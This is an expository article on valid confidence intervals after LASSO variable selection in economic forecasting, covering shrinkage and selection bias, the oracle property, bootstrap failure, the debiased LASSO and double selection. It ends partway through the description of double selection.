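# Valid inference after LASSO selection, and the instability of the selected variables, in forecasting

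## Forecasting with the LASSO and what a confidence interval promises

The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) is a form of linear regression that estimates coefficients and chooses variables in one step. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) named the method, and forecasters in economics and finance now use it routinely when they have more candidate predictors than one regression can hold. If a forecaster then fits an ordinary regression to the selected predictors, the standard errors are usually too small, because the textbook formula assumes the predictors were chosen before anyone saw the data. The selection also tends to change as new data arrive. Valid inference after selection is the study of what a forecaster can report instead of the textbook standard errors.

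### Many predictors, few observations

Suppose a forecaster wants next month's inflation and has p predictors today: past inflation, interest rates, surveys, commodity prices. The forecasting regression is

y(t+1) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + βₚxₚ(t) + u(t+1),

where u is the part of next month's value that the predictors miss. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, set the problem up this way for any horizon and treat the β's as the best linear projection, meaning the coefficients that would give the smallest mean squared error to someone who knew the whole population. Lags lengthen the list fast. Thirty series, each with its current value and three lags, already make 120 predictors, which is ten years of monthly data.

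Least squares fits any sample perfectly once there are as many predictors as observations, whatever the predictors are. The trouble starts well before that. If predictors and errors are normal and independent over time, and the errors have variance σ², a least-squares forecast from T observations has expected squared error

σ² × (1 + p/(T − p − 1)).

With T = 120 and ten predictors, the expected out-of-sample loss is 9 percent above σ². With 100 predictors it is more than six times σ², yet the fit looks excellent because the average squared in-sample residual is only σ²/6. The excess over σ² is estimation risk, the loss from using estimated instead of true coefficients. Unless the 100 predictors are extremely informative, a forecaster would do better to ignore them all.

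### The penalty and what it does to a coefficient

The LASSO chooses the coefficients b that minimise

(1/2T) × Σ (y(t+1) − b₁x₁(t) − … − bₚxₚ(t))² + λ × (|b₁| + … + |bₚ|).

The first part rewards fit and the second penalizes the absolute size of every coefficient. The penalty level λ sets the weight on the second part. At λ = 0 the answer is least squares, and a large enough λ sets every coefficient to zero. Authors scale the two parts differently, so the same λ may give different estimates in different programs. The penalty also depends on the units of the predictors. An interest rate in percent needs a coefficient a hundred times larger than the same rate in basis points, so its penalty is a hundred times larger. Forecasters therefore put all predictors on the same scale first.

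When the predictors have equal scale and are uncorrelated with each other, the problem splits into p separate ones. For each predictor with least-squares estimate z, the LASSO minimises ½(z − b)² + λ|b|. Moving b away from zero improves the fit at rate |z| to begin with and costs λ. If |z| is below λ the move never pays, and the coefficient is exactly zero. If |z| is above λ, the move pays until the remaining gap between z and b equals λ. So every surviving coefficient ends up λ closer to zero than its least-squares estimate. With λ = 0.30:

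| Least-squares estimate | LASSO coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0 |

The selected set consists of the predictors with non-zero coefficients, here the first two. The second was only narrowly selected, and would have been dropped if its least-squares estimate had been 0.29.

With correlated predictors there is no such formula, but the usual algorithm uses the same thresholding step. It takes one predictor at a time, fits it to the part of the outcome that the others leave unexplained, applies the threshold to its coefficient, and cycles through the predictors until the coefficients stop changing (Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer, 2019, *lassopack*).

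The LASSO works best when the relation is sparse, meaning that a few predictors carry nearly all the signal. In a dense relation, many predictors carry a little each. One predictor with a coefficient of 0.5 explains as much variance as a hundred uncorrelated ones with coefficients of 0.05 (0.5² = 100 × 0.05²), but a threshold of 0.30 would shrink the first coefficient to 0.2 and, in most samples, set all the others to zero.

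### Choosing the penalty level

Forecasters set λ in three main ways. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, five blocks, fits the LASSO on four of them for each λ on a grid, and measures the squared error on the fifth, holding out each block in turn. The forecaster then picks the λ with the smallest average error. The one-standard-error rule, one of the alternatives compared in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026), is stricter. It raises λ past that point as long as the average error stays within one standard error of its minimum. With time series, random blocks let the model train on later data and predict earlier data, so many forecasters use a rolling version that fits on data up to some date and predicts what follows.

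Information criteria need no refitting. They add a penalty for each non-zero coefficient to T × log(average squared residual). The penalty is 2 under Akaike's criterion (AIC) and log T under the Bayesian one (BIC), and the extended BIC increases it further when there are many candidates. The plain BIC breaks down when there are at least as many predictors as observations, because a nearly perfect fit sends the first term towards minus infinity. In this situation, it kept 50 to 61 of the 80 candidates in the simulations of *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, although only five mattered.

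Theory-based rules start from the noise. Even a useless predictor has some sample correlation with the error, and λ should exceed the largest such correlation among all p candidates. Chetverikov (2024), in *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics*, gives the formula for normal errors with constant variance, which in the scaling used here is

λ = c × (σ/√T) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2p)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function, c = 1.1 and α = 0.1/log(max(p, T)). For T = 120, p = 100 and σ = 1 this comes to about 0.37. A least-squares estimate on an uncorrelated predictor would have a standard error of about 0.09, so a predictor has to clear roughly four standard errors to get in. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends the same c with α = 0.05, which lowers λ only to 0.35. In practice σ is unknown, and the forecaster estimates it from the residuals of a preliminary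 LASSO.

### Why the best forecasting penalty keeps too many variables

Cross-validation usually picks a much smaller λ than the theory requires, because a single λ both removes useless predictors and shrinks useful ones. Chetverikov notes that in simulations the cross-validated λ is typically below the theory's lower bound.

An example with uncorrelated predictors illustrates the size of the conflict between forecasting and variable selection. There are 400 observations, the noise variance is one, and of the 100 predictors, five have large coefficients and 95 have coefficients of zero. Each least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The λ that minimises expected forecast error is about 0.07, or 1.4 standard errors, and at that level the LASSO selects about 15 of the 95 useless predictors. These add little to the forecast error because their coefficients are tiny after shrinkage.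 Reducing the expected number of useless predictors selected to one takes a λ of about 0.13. That shrinks each of the five large coefficients by 0.13 instead of 0.07, and estimation risk nearly doubles, from 0.051 to 0.095.

Ahrens and colleagues ran a harder version, with 200 observations, 100 correlated predictors, 20 of them relevant, and a noise standard deviation of one. The results in the last column use least squares coefficients, estimated on the selected predictors, instead of the LASSO coefficients.

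| Rule for λ | Useless predictors kept | Forecast error, LASSO | Forecast error, refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 18.6 | 1.120 | 1.181 |
| Cross-validation | 5.6 | 1.078 | 1.100 |
| BIC | 1.5 | 1.081 | 1.073 |
| Theory-based | 0.3 | 1.158 | 1.060 |

Least squares on the 20 relevant predictors, which nobody could run in practice, scored 1.057. Cross-validation gives better LASSO forecasts than the stricter theory-based rule, even though it keeps about twenty times as many useless variables. After refitting, the theory-based rule forecasts better. So shrinkage hurts the theory-based rule here, and I would not read the table as evidence that the extra variables help. The design does favour refitting, though, because the true model is exactly sparse and every relevant coefficient equals one.

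*A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) reports that, in theory too, cross-validation finds a λ that suits prediction but does not recover the true set of variables, even in large samples. Recovering that set takes a larger penalty, which increases bias. Hendry's section of Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, similarly recommends a loose significance level of 10 to 16 percent when variables are selected by significance tests for forecasting. A forecaster who tunes λ for accuracy should therefore expect the selected set to include some irrelevant variables.

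### Rolling windows and out-of-sample evaluation

In-sample fit overstates how well a model forecasts when its predictors were chosen from many candidates, so forecasters judge the model on data not used to fit it. With 240 months of data, they might estimate on months 1 to 120 and forecast month 121, then estimate on months 2 to 121 and forecast month 122, and so on, for 120 forecasts in all. The estimation sample here is a rolling window, which keeps the same length as it moves forward. An expanding window always starts at month 1 and grows. A rolling window drops old data, which helps if the relation between the predictors and the outcome has changed but wastes information if it has not. Neighbouring rolling windows in this example share 119 of their 120 months.

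The evaluation is valid only if every step, including the choice of λ, uses only past data. Ahrens and colleagues extend this rule to rescaling, because a mean or standard deviation computed from the full sample carries information from the test period into the training data.

### Coverage and long-run variance

The coverage of a confidence interval is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains its target, and a 95 percent interval should have coverage of 0.95. An estimate of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.10 gives the usual 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 0.55. The 95 percent describes the procedure that produces the interval, and the procedure achieves that coverage only if the standard error is right and the estimate centres on the target. Both conditions are in doubt for the naive interval, which is computed as if the selected model had been fixed before seeing the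 data.

Time series can spoil the standard error with no selection at all. If the data are serially correlated, neighbouring observations partly repeat each other, and an average of T of them is less precise than the usual formula implies. The right quantity is the long-run variance,

Ω = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γₖ the covariance between observations k periods apart. The standard error of the average is then √(Ω/T). If each value carries over half of the previous one plus fresh noise, Ω is three times γ₀. An interval that uses γ₀ is too narrow by a factor of 1.7, and its coverage in large samples is about 74 percent instead of 95. In a forecasting regression the series that matters is the product of the predictor and the error, xⱼ(t)u(t+1). Forecasts several months ahead are especially exposed, because consecutive errors share most of the same shocks.

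Dependence also affects the choice of λ. Chetverikov shows that in the extreme case where observations come in groups of L identical copies, the correct theory-based penalty is √L times the one from the standard formula. The calculation is for clustered data, but the same reasoning applies to persistent series.

### Two coefficients with the same name

An interval also needs a target, and after selection there are two candidates. Suppose a forecaster predicts next quarter's growth from two business surveys, each with variance one, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. In the population,

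growth = 0 × (survey A) + 0.5 × (survey B) + error.

The full-model coefficient is a predictor's coefficient in the regression on all candidate predictors. For survey A it is 0, so anyone who already has survey B gains nothing from A.

Suppose that in one sample the LASSO keeps only survey A. The selected-model coefficient is the coefficient in the population regression on the selected predictors alone. For survey A it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because A now stands in for B. If the LASSO had kept both surveys, A's selected-model coefficient would have been 0. If it had kept only B, A would not have had a selected-model coefficient.

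An interval from 0.3 to 0.5 around survey A's coefficient therefore contains 0.4, the slope of the best forecast from that survey alone, but not 0, the full-model coefficient. A forecaster who has only survey A needs the first value, while an economist asking whether A contains anything that B lacks needs the second. The full-model coefficient also depends on which candidate variables are listed. If survey B were removed from the list before the analysis started, A's full-model coefficient would be 0.4 too.

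Much of the disagreement over inference after the LASSO comes from whether an author wants intervals for the coefficients of the selected model or for those of the true model, which here means the regression on all the candidate variables. Masini and colleagues classify the main methods by this distinction. The intervals of Lee and co-authors (2016) are for the selected model, while those of van de Geer and co-authors (2014) and of Belloni and co-authors (2014) are for the true model.

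## How choosing variables from the data distorts standard errors

A forecaster who runs the LASSO and then reports a naive interval for a full-model coefficient faces four separate distortions. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero. If the LASSO drops a relevant predictor, the coefficient of a correlated predictor absorbs its effect. Predictors that get in tend to have overestimated coefficients, because only large estimates pass the threshold. Finally, different samples lead to different models, so the estimate follows a mixture of several distributions that one standard error cannot describe. (The search for a good fit also understates the residual variance, which matters most for forecast intervals.)

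### Shrinkage

In the earlier example with 400 observations and 100 uncorrelated predictors, the λ that gives the best forecasts is about 0.07, or 1.4 standard errors. The LASSO coefficient of a strong predictor is therefore centred about 1.4 standard errors too close to zero, so an interval of ±1.96 standard errors around it contains the true coefficient in only 71 percent of samples. At the stricter λ of 0.13, which selects about one useless predictor, coverage falls to 26 percent.

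If the forecaster chooses λ by cross-validation, more data does not shrink this bias relative to the standard error. *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the Validity of Bootstrap* (Choudhury and Das, 2025) proves, for a fixed number of predictors and independent errors, that the cross-validated λ falls at the rate 1/√T. The bias therefore falls at that rate too, as does the standard error. Recovering the right predictors requires a larger λ that falls more slowly than 1/√T, and the bias then grows relative to the standard error.

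Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, argue that anyone who chooses a shrinking estimator should accept intervals that are biased toward zero too, and should ask only that coverage is right on average across all p coefficients. Their intervals roughly achieve this, but coverage varies widely between coefficients. In one sparse simulation with a nominal level of 80 percent, coverage was 96 percent for coefficients that were exactly zero and 33 percent for the largest ones. Harris and Breheny acknowledge that people usually care most about the large coefficients, and reply that the same complaint applies to the LASSO estimates themselves. That is fair, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to make a statement about one predictor.

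Refitting by least squares removes the shrinkage and leaves the other three distortions in place.

### Dropping a predictor that matters

A coefficient can absorb the effect of an omitted predictor. With the two business surveys, omitting survey B raised survey A's coefficient from 0 to 0.4.

The LASSO is especially likely to make such an omission when two predictors are positively correlated and have effects of opposite sign. Suppose growth depends on a long-term interest rate with coefficient 0.5 and a short-term rate with coefficient −0.4, both scaled to variance one, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The forecast depends mostly on the gap between the rates. Each rate predicts little on its own, since the long rate's covariance with growth is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.14 and the short rate's is 0.05. With λ = 0.07 and no sampling noise, the LASSO keeps the long rate with a coefficient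 of 0.07 and drops the short rate. Refitting without the short rate gives the long rate a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.5 in the full model.

With 400 observations and a noise variance of one, the naive interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.24. In a regression on both rates, each coefficient would have been more than three standard errors from zero, on average. So the LASSO dropped a predictor that an ordinary t-test would usually have kept, and the naive interval for the remaining coefficient was narrow but centered on the wrong value.

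Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, found that the LASSO can systematically omit relevant controls even in samples that look large. In one simulation with 10,000 observations and 4,000 controls, of which only five mattered, it missed relevant controls often enough to bias double selection and the debiased LASSO, two methods designed to tolerate such misses. The LASSO tends to miss a control if its coefficient times its standard deviation is small compared with the noise. Rescaling the control doesn't help, because the coefficient adjusts to keep the product the same. Wüthrich and Zhu mention persistence over time as one source of low variability, so forecasters have reason to expect the problem.

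### Estimates that had to be large to get in

In the example with 400 observations, the LASSO at λ = 0.07 selects about 15 useless predictors, those whose least-squares estimates happen to lie more than 1.4 standard errors from zero. After refitting, these estimates lie on average 1.85 standard errors from zero, although their true coefficients are all zero. About five of the 15 naive intervals exclude zero, so a third of the selected useless predictors look significant to the forecaster, instead of the 5 percent expected from valid 95 percent intervals.

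Even without the LASSO, a regression on all 100 predictors would produce about five false positives among the useless ones, alongside 90 useless predictors that look insignificant. The LASSO drops most of those 90 from the results.

A stricter penalty makes this worse for the predictors that are selected. At λ = 0.13, LASSO selects a useless predictor only if its estimate is more than 2.6 standard errors from zero. The naive interval extends only 1.96 standard errors each way, so it excludes the true value of zero for every useless predictor selected, and coverage among these predictors is 0%.

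Useful but weak predictors suffer the same exaggeration. The LASSO's own shrinkage partly offsets it, and refitting brings it back.

### Two predictors, worked by hand

*On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald, 2015) gives an exact coverage formula for a simple case. Suppose a forecaster always keeps survey A, and keeps survey B only if its t-statistic exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41 in absolute value, which is the AIC rule for one extra predictor. The forecaster wants a 95 percent interval for A's coefficient in the full model. The errors are normal with a known variance. The surveys have a correlation of 0.9 in absolute value, and so do their coefficient estimates in the regression on both. These two correlations have opposite signs, but the sign does not affect coverage. B's true coefficient is 1.3 standard errors above zero.

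B's t-statistic is then normal with mean 1.3 and standard deviation one. The forecaster drops B when it falls between −1.41 and 1.41, which has probability

Φ(1.41 − 1.3) − Φ(−1.41 − 1.3) = 0.545 − 0.003 = 0.542.

With B dropped, A's coefficient absorbs 0.9 times B's coefficient, which biases it upward by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times A's standard error in the regression on both surveys. The reported standard error is only √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.436 times that size, because the regression no longer has to separate A's effect from B's. In units of this reported standard error, A's estimate is centred 1.17/0.436 = 2.68 too high. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, so it contains the true value only if noise lowers the estimate by at least 0.72 standard errors, which has probability 0.234. The selection step requires no further correction, because A's estimate in the regression on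 A alone is independent of B's t-statistic in the regression on both.

When B is kept, both estimates are biased even though coverage, at 93.9 percent, looks almost fine. B's estimate averages 2.14 standard errors when the truth is 1.3, because only large estimates pass the cutoff. A's estimate shifts the other way, averaging 0.76 standard errors too low.

| | B dropped | B kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
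| Probability | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Average error of A's estimate | +1.17 | −0.76 |
| Reported standard error | 0.436 | 1 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 23.4% | 93.9% |

The errors and standard errors in the table are in units of A's standard error in the regression on both surveys. Overall coverage is 0.542 × 0.234 + 0.458 × 0.939 = 0.557.

With the same numbers, the mixture distribution of A's estimate has two humps, a narrow one about 1.2 standard errors above the true value and a wider one about 0.6 below it. The dip between them is only a quarter of a standard error from the true value. An ordinary least-squares estimate is most likely to land near the true value, and A's estimate is less than half as likely as the ordinary one to land there. Computing the standard error more carefully would not make this distribution normal.

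The LASSO also amounts to a t-test in this setting if the forecaster leaves A unpenalised. It keeps B exactly when the absolute value of B's t-statistic exceeds λ√T/(σ√(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between the surveys. With T = 400, σ = 1, r = 0.9 and λ = 0.07, the cutoff is 3.2, compared with 1.41 for AIC. The coverage formula then gives about 9 percent at the worst value of B's coefficient, compared with about 56 percent for AIC.

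How much selection harms A's interval here depends heavily on the correlation between the two estimates and on the target. If the estimates are uncorrelated, selection does no harm, and Leeb and colleagues found that naive coverage was still about 95 percent at a correlation of 0.1. If the target is A's coefficient in the selected model, the same naive interval's coverage never falls below about 91 percent in this example.

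Real predictors can be correlated enough for this problem to matter. Leeb and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Kabaila and Leeb of 30 observations on peak water flow from watersheds, with ten explanatory variables including the constant. The naive 95 percent interval for the rainfall coefficient had a minimum coverage of at most 63 percent.

### Why a larger sample does not cure it

The coverage in the example depends on the correlation between the two estimates, the cutoff, and how many standard errors B's coefficient is from zero. The sample size affects coverage only through the standard error. With T = 100 and σ = 1, the standard error of B's coefficient is 0.23, so the bad value of the coefficient is 1.3 × 0.23 = 0.30. Quadrupling the sample size halves both the standard error and the bad value.

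| Observations | Coverage if B's coefficient is 0.30 | Coefficient at which coverage is 56% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 56% | 0.30 |
| 400 | 86% | 0.15 |
| 1,600 | 95% | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.03 |

If the coefficient is fixed at 0.30, the coverage problem goes away as the sample grows, but the lowest coverage over all possible coefficients is 56 percent at every sample size. Statisticians call the first result pointwise, and they call a guarantee uniform if it holds for all coefficient values at once.

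Replacing AIC with BIC lowers the minimum coverage, even though BIC picks the right model with probability approaching one as the sample grows. BIC's cutoff is √(log T), which rises with the sample size. The formula gives a minimum coverage of about 33 percent with 100 observations, 20 percent with 1,000 and 12 percent with 10,000. With a higher cutoff, the forecaster drops B more often when its coefficient is modest, and the bias is larger when that happens.

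The distortion matters in practice if any relevant coefficient is between about one and three standard errors from zero in the forecaster's sample. With a hundred macroeconomic predictors and ten years of monthly data, it would be surprising if none were. One can object that a coefficient that shrinks as T grows is artificial, because the economy's coefficients do not depend on the sample size, but a forecaster has only one sample. The objection does have force where every coefficient is either exactly zero or very large. In the AIC example, coverage is 91 percent when B's coefficient is zero and is back to 95 percent when it is four standard errors from zero.

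### The oracle property

The oracle property is an influential form of the pointwise view in the literature on penalised regression. An estimator has this property if, as the sample grows, it sets exactly the right coefficients to zero and estimates the others as precisely as if the right predictors were known in advance. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* reports that Fan and Li established the property in 2001 for SCAD, an estimator that penalises large coefficients less than the LASSO does. Zou did the same in 2006 for the adaptive LASSO, which gives each coefficient its own penalty based on a preliminary estimate.

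Naive intervals appeared valid for methods that select the right variables with probability approaching one. The textbook standard errors for those variables would then also be right in the limit, with no correction needed for the search. This argument does not cover the LASSO with a cross-validated λ, whose probability of selecting the right set does not approach one, but it does cover SCAD, the adaptive LASSO, and least squares after selection by BIC.

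Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, called it a myth that consistent model selection has no effect on later inference in large samples. They argue that the oracle property holds for each fixed value of the coefficients, but the sample size needed for the limit to be a good approximation depends on that value. Any given sample is too small for some coefficients close to zero. The BIC figures above are an example, since coverage tends to 95 percent for any fixed coefficient of B while the minimum over all coefficients keeps falling as the sample grows. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) describes the same pattern for several consistent selection procedures, with worst-case coverage falling to zero.

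*Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (2007) traces the problem to a textbook example. Hodges' estimator of a mean equals the sample average if the average is larger than T^(−1/4) in absolute value, where T is the number of observations, and zero otherwise. It has the oracle property, which means that in large samples it is almost always exactly right if the true mean is zero, and behaves like the sample average if the true mean is any other fixed value. With T = 10,000 and data with variance one, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error of the average is 0.01. If the true mean is 0.05, the estimator almost always returns zero, so its error is five standard errors and its mean squared error is 25 times that of the average. With 100 million observations and a true mean of 0.005, the error is 50 standard errors and the mean squared error is 2,500 times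 that of the average.

Leeb and Pötscher proved that if an estimator finds the zero coefficients with probability approaching one, its largest possible mean squared error, relative to the sampling variance, grows without limit as the sample grows. Suppose the true coefficient is s standard errors from zero, for some fixed s. However large the sample, data generated with this coefficient are hard to tell apart from data generated with a coefficient of zero. An estimator that almost always returns zero when the true coefficient is zero must therefore also almost always return zero when it is s standard errors away. Its error is then s standard errors, and s can be as large as one likes. For least squares on all predictors, the relative mean squared error stays bounded.

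Leeb and Pötscher simulated SCAD in an eight-predictor design that Fan and Li had used. Fan and Li had evaluated SCAD at a single set of true coefficients, three large and five zero. Leeb and Pötscher moved the coefficients slightly away from those values. When they tuned SCAD to find the zeros, its worst-case performance relative to least squares deteriorated as the sample grew. Chatterjee and Lahiri, who studied the adaptive LASSO when the number of predictors grows with the sample, found that intervals based on the oracle distribution often have poor coverage.

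The abstract of the 2005 article describes an "impossibility" result about estimating the actual distribution of the estimate after selection, which could otherwise be used to build an interval. According to the two surveys, the difficulty is that correcting A's interval requires knowing how many standard errors B's coefficient is from zero. The best available estimate of that distance is B's t-statistic, which has a standard deviation of one at every sample size. With 100 observations or a million, a t-statistic of 1.3 is compatible with true distances of both zero and three, which require very different corrections.

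### Why the bootstrap does not repair the LASSO

The bootstrap is the standard tool when an estimator has no usable formula for its standard error. The forecaster creates many artificial samples, applies the whole procedure to each, including the selection of variables, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Because the procedure repeats the selection on every sample, it seems that the spread should account for the selection's effect.

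The residual bootstrap does not correct the standard errors, because it treats the LASSO estimate as the true coefficient. Consider a useless predictor that is uncorrelated with the others, and a λ of 1.4 standard errors. The LASSO correctly sets this predictor's coefficient to zero in 84 percent of samples. Suppose that the least-squares estimate in the forecaster's sample happens to be 2.4 standard errors, so the LASSO estimate is 1.0. The forecaster then builds bootstrap samples by adding reshuffled residuals to the LASSO fit. In these samples the true coefficient is 1.0, and the LASSO returns zero about 65 percent of the time, which is one standard error too low. If the original LASSO estimate had been zero, the LASSO would usually have been exactly right in the bootstrap samples.

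The bootstrap's result thus depends on which sample was drawn, and a larger sample doesn't change that if λ shrinks in proportion to the standard error. Chatterjee and Lahiri (2010), in *Asymptotic properties of the residual bootstrap for lasso estimators*, proved that the bootstrap distribution converges to a random limit, and that the method may fail when one or more true coefficients are zero, which is the situation for which people use the LASSO.

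Harris and Breheny point out that resampling whole observations instead of residuals also makes the variance of each predictor differ from one artificial sample to the next. Low variance increases the shrinkage of a coefficient more than high variance reduces it, so the bootstrap estimates have more bias than the original. Harris and Breheny simulated this with ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and never sets them to zero, using 200 observations and 20, 100 or 200 predictors. Average coverage fell further below the nominal level as the number of predictors rose, and they found that the LASSO did even worse.

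The bootstrap can be modified to work with LASSO. *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (2017) credits Camponovo with a modified bootstrap that resamples whole observations, and develops another that puts random weights on the observations. Choudhury and Das adapted the random-weight version to a cross-validated λ. Before generating the artificial samples, they set the small LASSO coefficients to zero, so that irrelevant predictors are also irrelevant in those samples. They also choose λ afresh in every artificial sample, because reusing the original λ gives the wrong distribution. In their simulations with 25 predictors, 12 of them relevant, the coverage of a 90 percent confidence region for all the coefficients together was 61 percent with 30 observations, 78 percent with 50, 85 percent with 75 and 89 percent with 100.

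That design has no weak predictors. The smallest non-zero coefficient is 0.5, about four least-squares standard errors from zero at the largest sample size. Setting small coefficients to zero before resampling fixes the case where the true coefficient is exactly zero, but if it is small and non-zero, the forecaster removes a real effect from the model that generates the bootstrap data. In *Bootstrap Methods for Lasso-Type Estimators Under A Moving-Parameter Framework*, Cai and Lee prove that no bootstrap they consider estimates the distribution of LASSO-type estimators, including the adaptive LASSO and SCAD, uniformly well. Coefficients close to zero cause most of the problem. Leeb and Pötscher raised the same objection, and more computing does not get around it. Most of these results also assume independent errors, which is a further complication for forecasters.

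Statisticians and forecasters have responded to these problems in five ways. Some correct the full-model coefficients, either by removing the shrinkage bias or by searching for omitted predictors more than once. Others accept the selected set and construct intervals for the selected-model coefficients that account for the search. Many forecasters do not interpret the coefficients and judge the model only by the accuracy of its forecasts. Others repeat the selection on many subsamples or rolling windows and count how often each variable is selected. Some avoid selection by keeping every predictor and shrinking its coefficient, or by condensing the predictors into a few common factors.

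## Correcting the coefficient of the full model: the debiased LASSO and double selection

A predictor's full-model coefficient has the same meaning in every sample, whichever variables the LASSO selects. In the example with two surveys, suppose the LASSO keeps both surveys in one rolling window and only survey A in the next. A's selected-model coefficient rises from 0 to 0.4 although the economy has not changed, while its full-model coefficient is 0 in both windows. Estimates of the full-model coefficient are therefore comparable across windows, countries and studies that use the same list of candidate predictors.

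Adamek, Smeekes and Wilms (2021), in *Lasso Inference for High-Dimensional Time Series*, also argue that intervals for selected-model coefficients avoid omitted-variable bias only by assumption, and that the coefficients have no structural interpretation. When survey A is alone in the model, for example, the correct value is defined as 0.4, so there is no bias to correct.

When there are far fewer candidate predictors than observations, least squares on all of them gives a valid confidence interval without any selection. Two methods from 2014, the debiased LASSO and double selection, aim to give valid intervals when there are at least as many candidates as observations. Both start by removing from the predictor of interest whatever the other predictors explain.

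### Building the debiased LASSO

Zhang and Zhang, van de Geer and co-authors, and Javanmard and Montanari each published a version of the debiased LASSO in 2014. The derivation starts from a fact about least squares. Regress predictor j on all the other predictors and call the residuals v(t). Then j's coefficient in the full regression equals

Σ v(t)y(t+1) / Σ v(t)xⱼ(t).

This works because v is exactly uncorrelated with every other predictor in the sample, so the other predictors' effects on y drop out. With as many predictors as observations, the regression for predictor j fits perfectly, v is zero everywhere, and the formula becomes 0/0.

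The remedy is to run the regression for predictor j by LASSO, with its own penalty level λⱼ. The residuals v are then no longer zero, but they are slightly correlated with the other predictors. The LASSO's thresholding step guarantees that the sample covariance between v and any other predictor is at most λⱼ in absolute value. Each of the other predictors therefore leaks into the formula, with weight

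cₖ = Σ v(t)xₖ(t) / Σ v(t)xⱼ(t).

The leak adds up to the sum of cₖβₖ over the other predictors. The weights are known, and the original LASSO of y on all the predictors supplies an estimate of each βₖ, so the forecaster can subtract an estimate of the leak. The result is the debiased LASSO. With a little algebra it becomes

(LASSO coefficient of j) + Σ v(t)e(t+1) / Σ v(t)xⱼ(t),

where e is the residual of the original LASSO. If the LASSO has shrunk j's coefficient too far, part of j's effect remains in e, and v picks it up and adds it back.

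The error of this estimate has two parts:

Σ v(t)u(t+1) / Σ v(t)xⱼ(t) + Σ cₖ(βₖ − LASSO estimate of βₖ).

The first part is a weighted average of noise, so it is approximately normal in large samples. If the errors are independent with variance σ², its standard error is σ√(Σv²)/|Σvxⱼ|, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The second part is the bias that the subtraction did not remove. The method works if this remaining bias is small compared with the standard error.

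The two interest rates from the previous section show both parts. With coefficients of 0.5 on the long rate and −0.4 on the short rate, a correlation of 0.9 and 400 observations, the LASSO at λ = 0.07 dropped the short rate and gave the long rate a coefficient of 0.07. To debias this coefficient, we regress the long rate on the short rate by LASSO with the same penalty. The penalty shrinks the slope from 0.9 to 0.83, so v is the long rate minus 0.83 times the short rate. The correction adds 0.32, bringing the estimate to 0.39.

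| Method | Centre of the estimate | Standard error | Coverage of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refit on the long rate alone | 0.14 | 0.050 | 0% |
| Debiased, λⱼ = 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 75% |
| Debiased, λⱼ = 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.105 | 93% |
| Least squares on both rates | 0.50 | 0.115 | 95% |

These figures assume that the short rate's LASSO coefficient is zero in every sample. The remaining bias at λⱼ = 0.07 is 0.11, the weight on the short rate (0.07/0.253 = 0.28) times the error in its coefficient (0.4). A smaller λⱼ lowers the weight and widens the interval, and at λⱼ = 0 the method is least squares.

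To build intervals for all p coefficients, a forecaster needs p of these extra LASSO regressions. One interval needs only one.

### The sparsity condition

The remainder is a product of two small quantities. The weights cₖ are at most of order √(log p/T), because that is the usual size of λⱼ. The LASSO's errors in the other coefficients, added up in absolute value, are of order s√(log p/T), where s is the number of predictors with non-zero coefficients. Multiplying gives s log p/T, while the standard error is of order 1/√T. So the remainder is negligible if

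s log p / √T

is close to zero. The theorems behind both methods assume that this ratio tends to zero as the sample grows.

Neither the debiased LASSO nor double selection requires the LASSO to find the right predictors. If the ratio is small, their intervals are valid even when the LASSO misses a predictor whose coefficient is 1.3 standard errors from zero, the case in which the naive interval failed. Unlike the oracle property, this guarantee is also uniform over all sufficiently sparse coefficient vectors.

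But the ratio is large in ordinary forecasting samples. With 100 candidates, of which five matter, it is 2.1 for ten years of monthly data and 0.86 for sixty years. The theory gives no cutoff below which the ratio is small enough, because the ratio is multiplied by a constant that is unknown in practice.

The version of van de Geer and co-authors also needs the regression of each predictor on the others to be sparse. Exact sparsity would be implausible in these regressions because it would make many macroeconomic series uncorrelated. Adamek and colleagues require only weak sparsity, which limits the sum of |coefficient|^r for some r between 0 and 1. If the coefficients on successive lags are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, none is zero, but the sum with r = ½ is only 2.4. For a hundred coefficients of 0.05, the sum is 22. Javanmard and Montanari choose the weights v differently and need no sparsity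 among the predictors, but they still need the outcome regression to be sparse.

### Double selection

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen proposed double selection in 2014 for economists who want to estimate the effect of one variable and have many possible controls. For a forecaster, the variable of interest might be a new survey, and the controls would be all the predictors already in use.

1. Run a LASSO of the outcome on the controls, leaving out the survey.
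2. Run a LASSO of the survey on the controls.
3. Run least squares of the outcome on the survey and every control that either LASSO selected, and use the ordinary robust standard error for the survey's coefficient.

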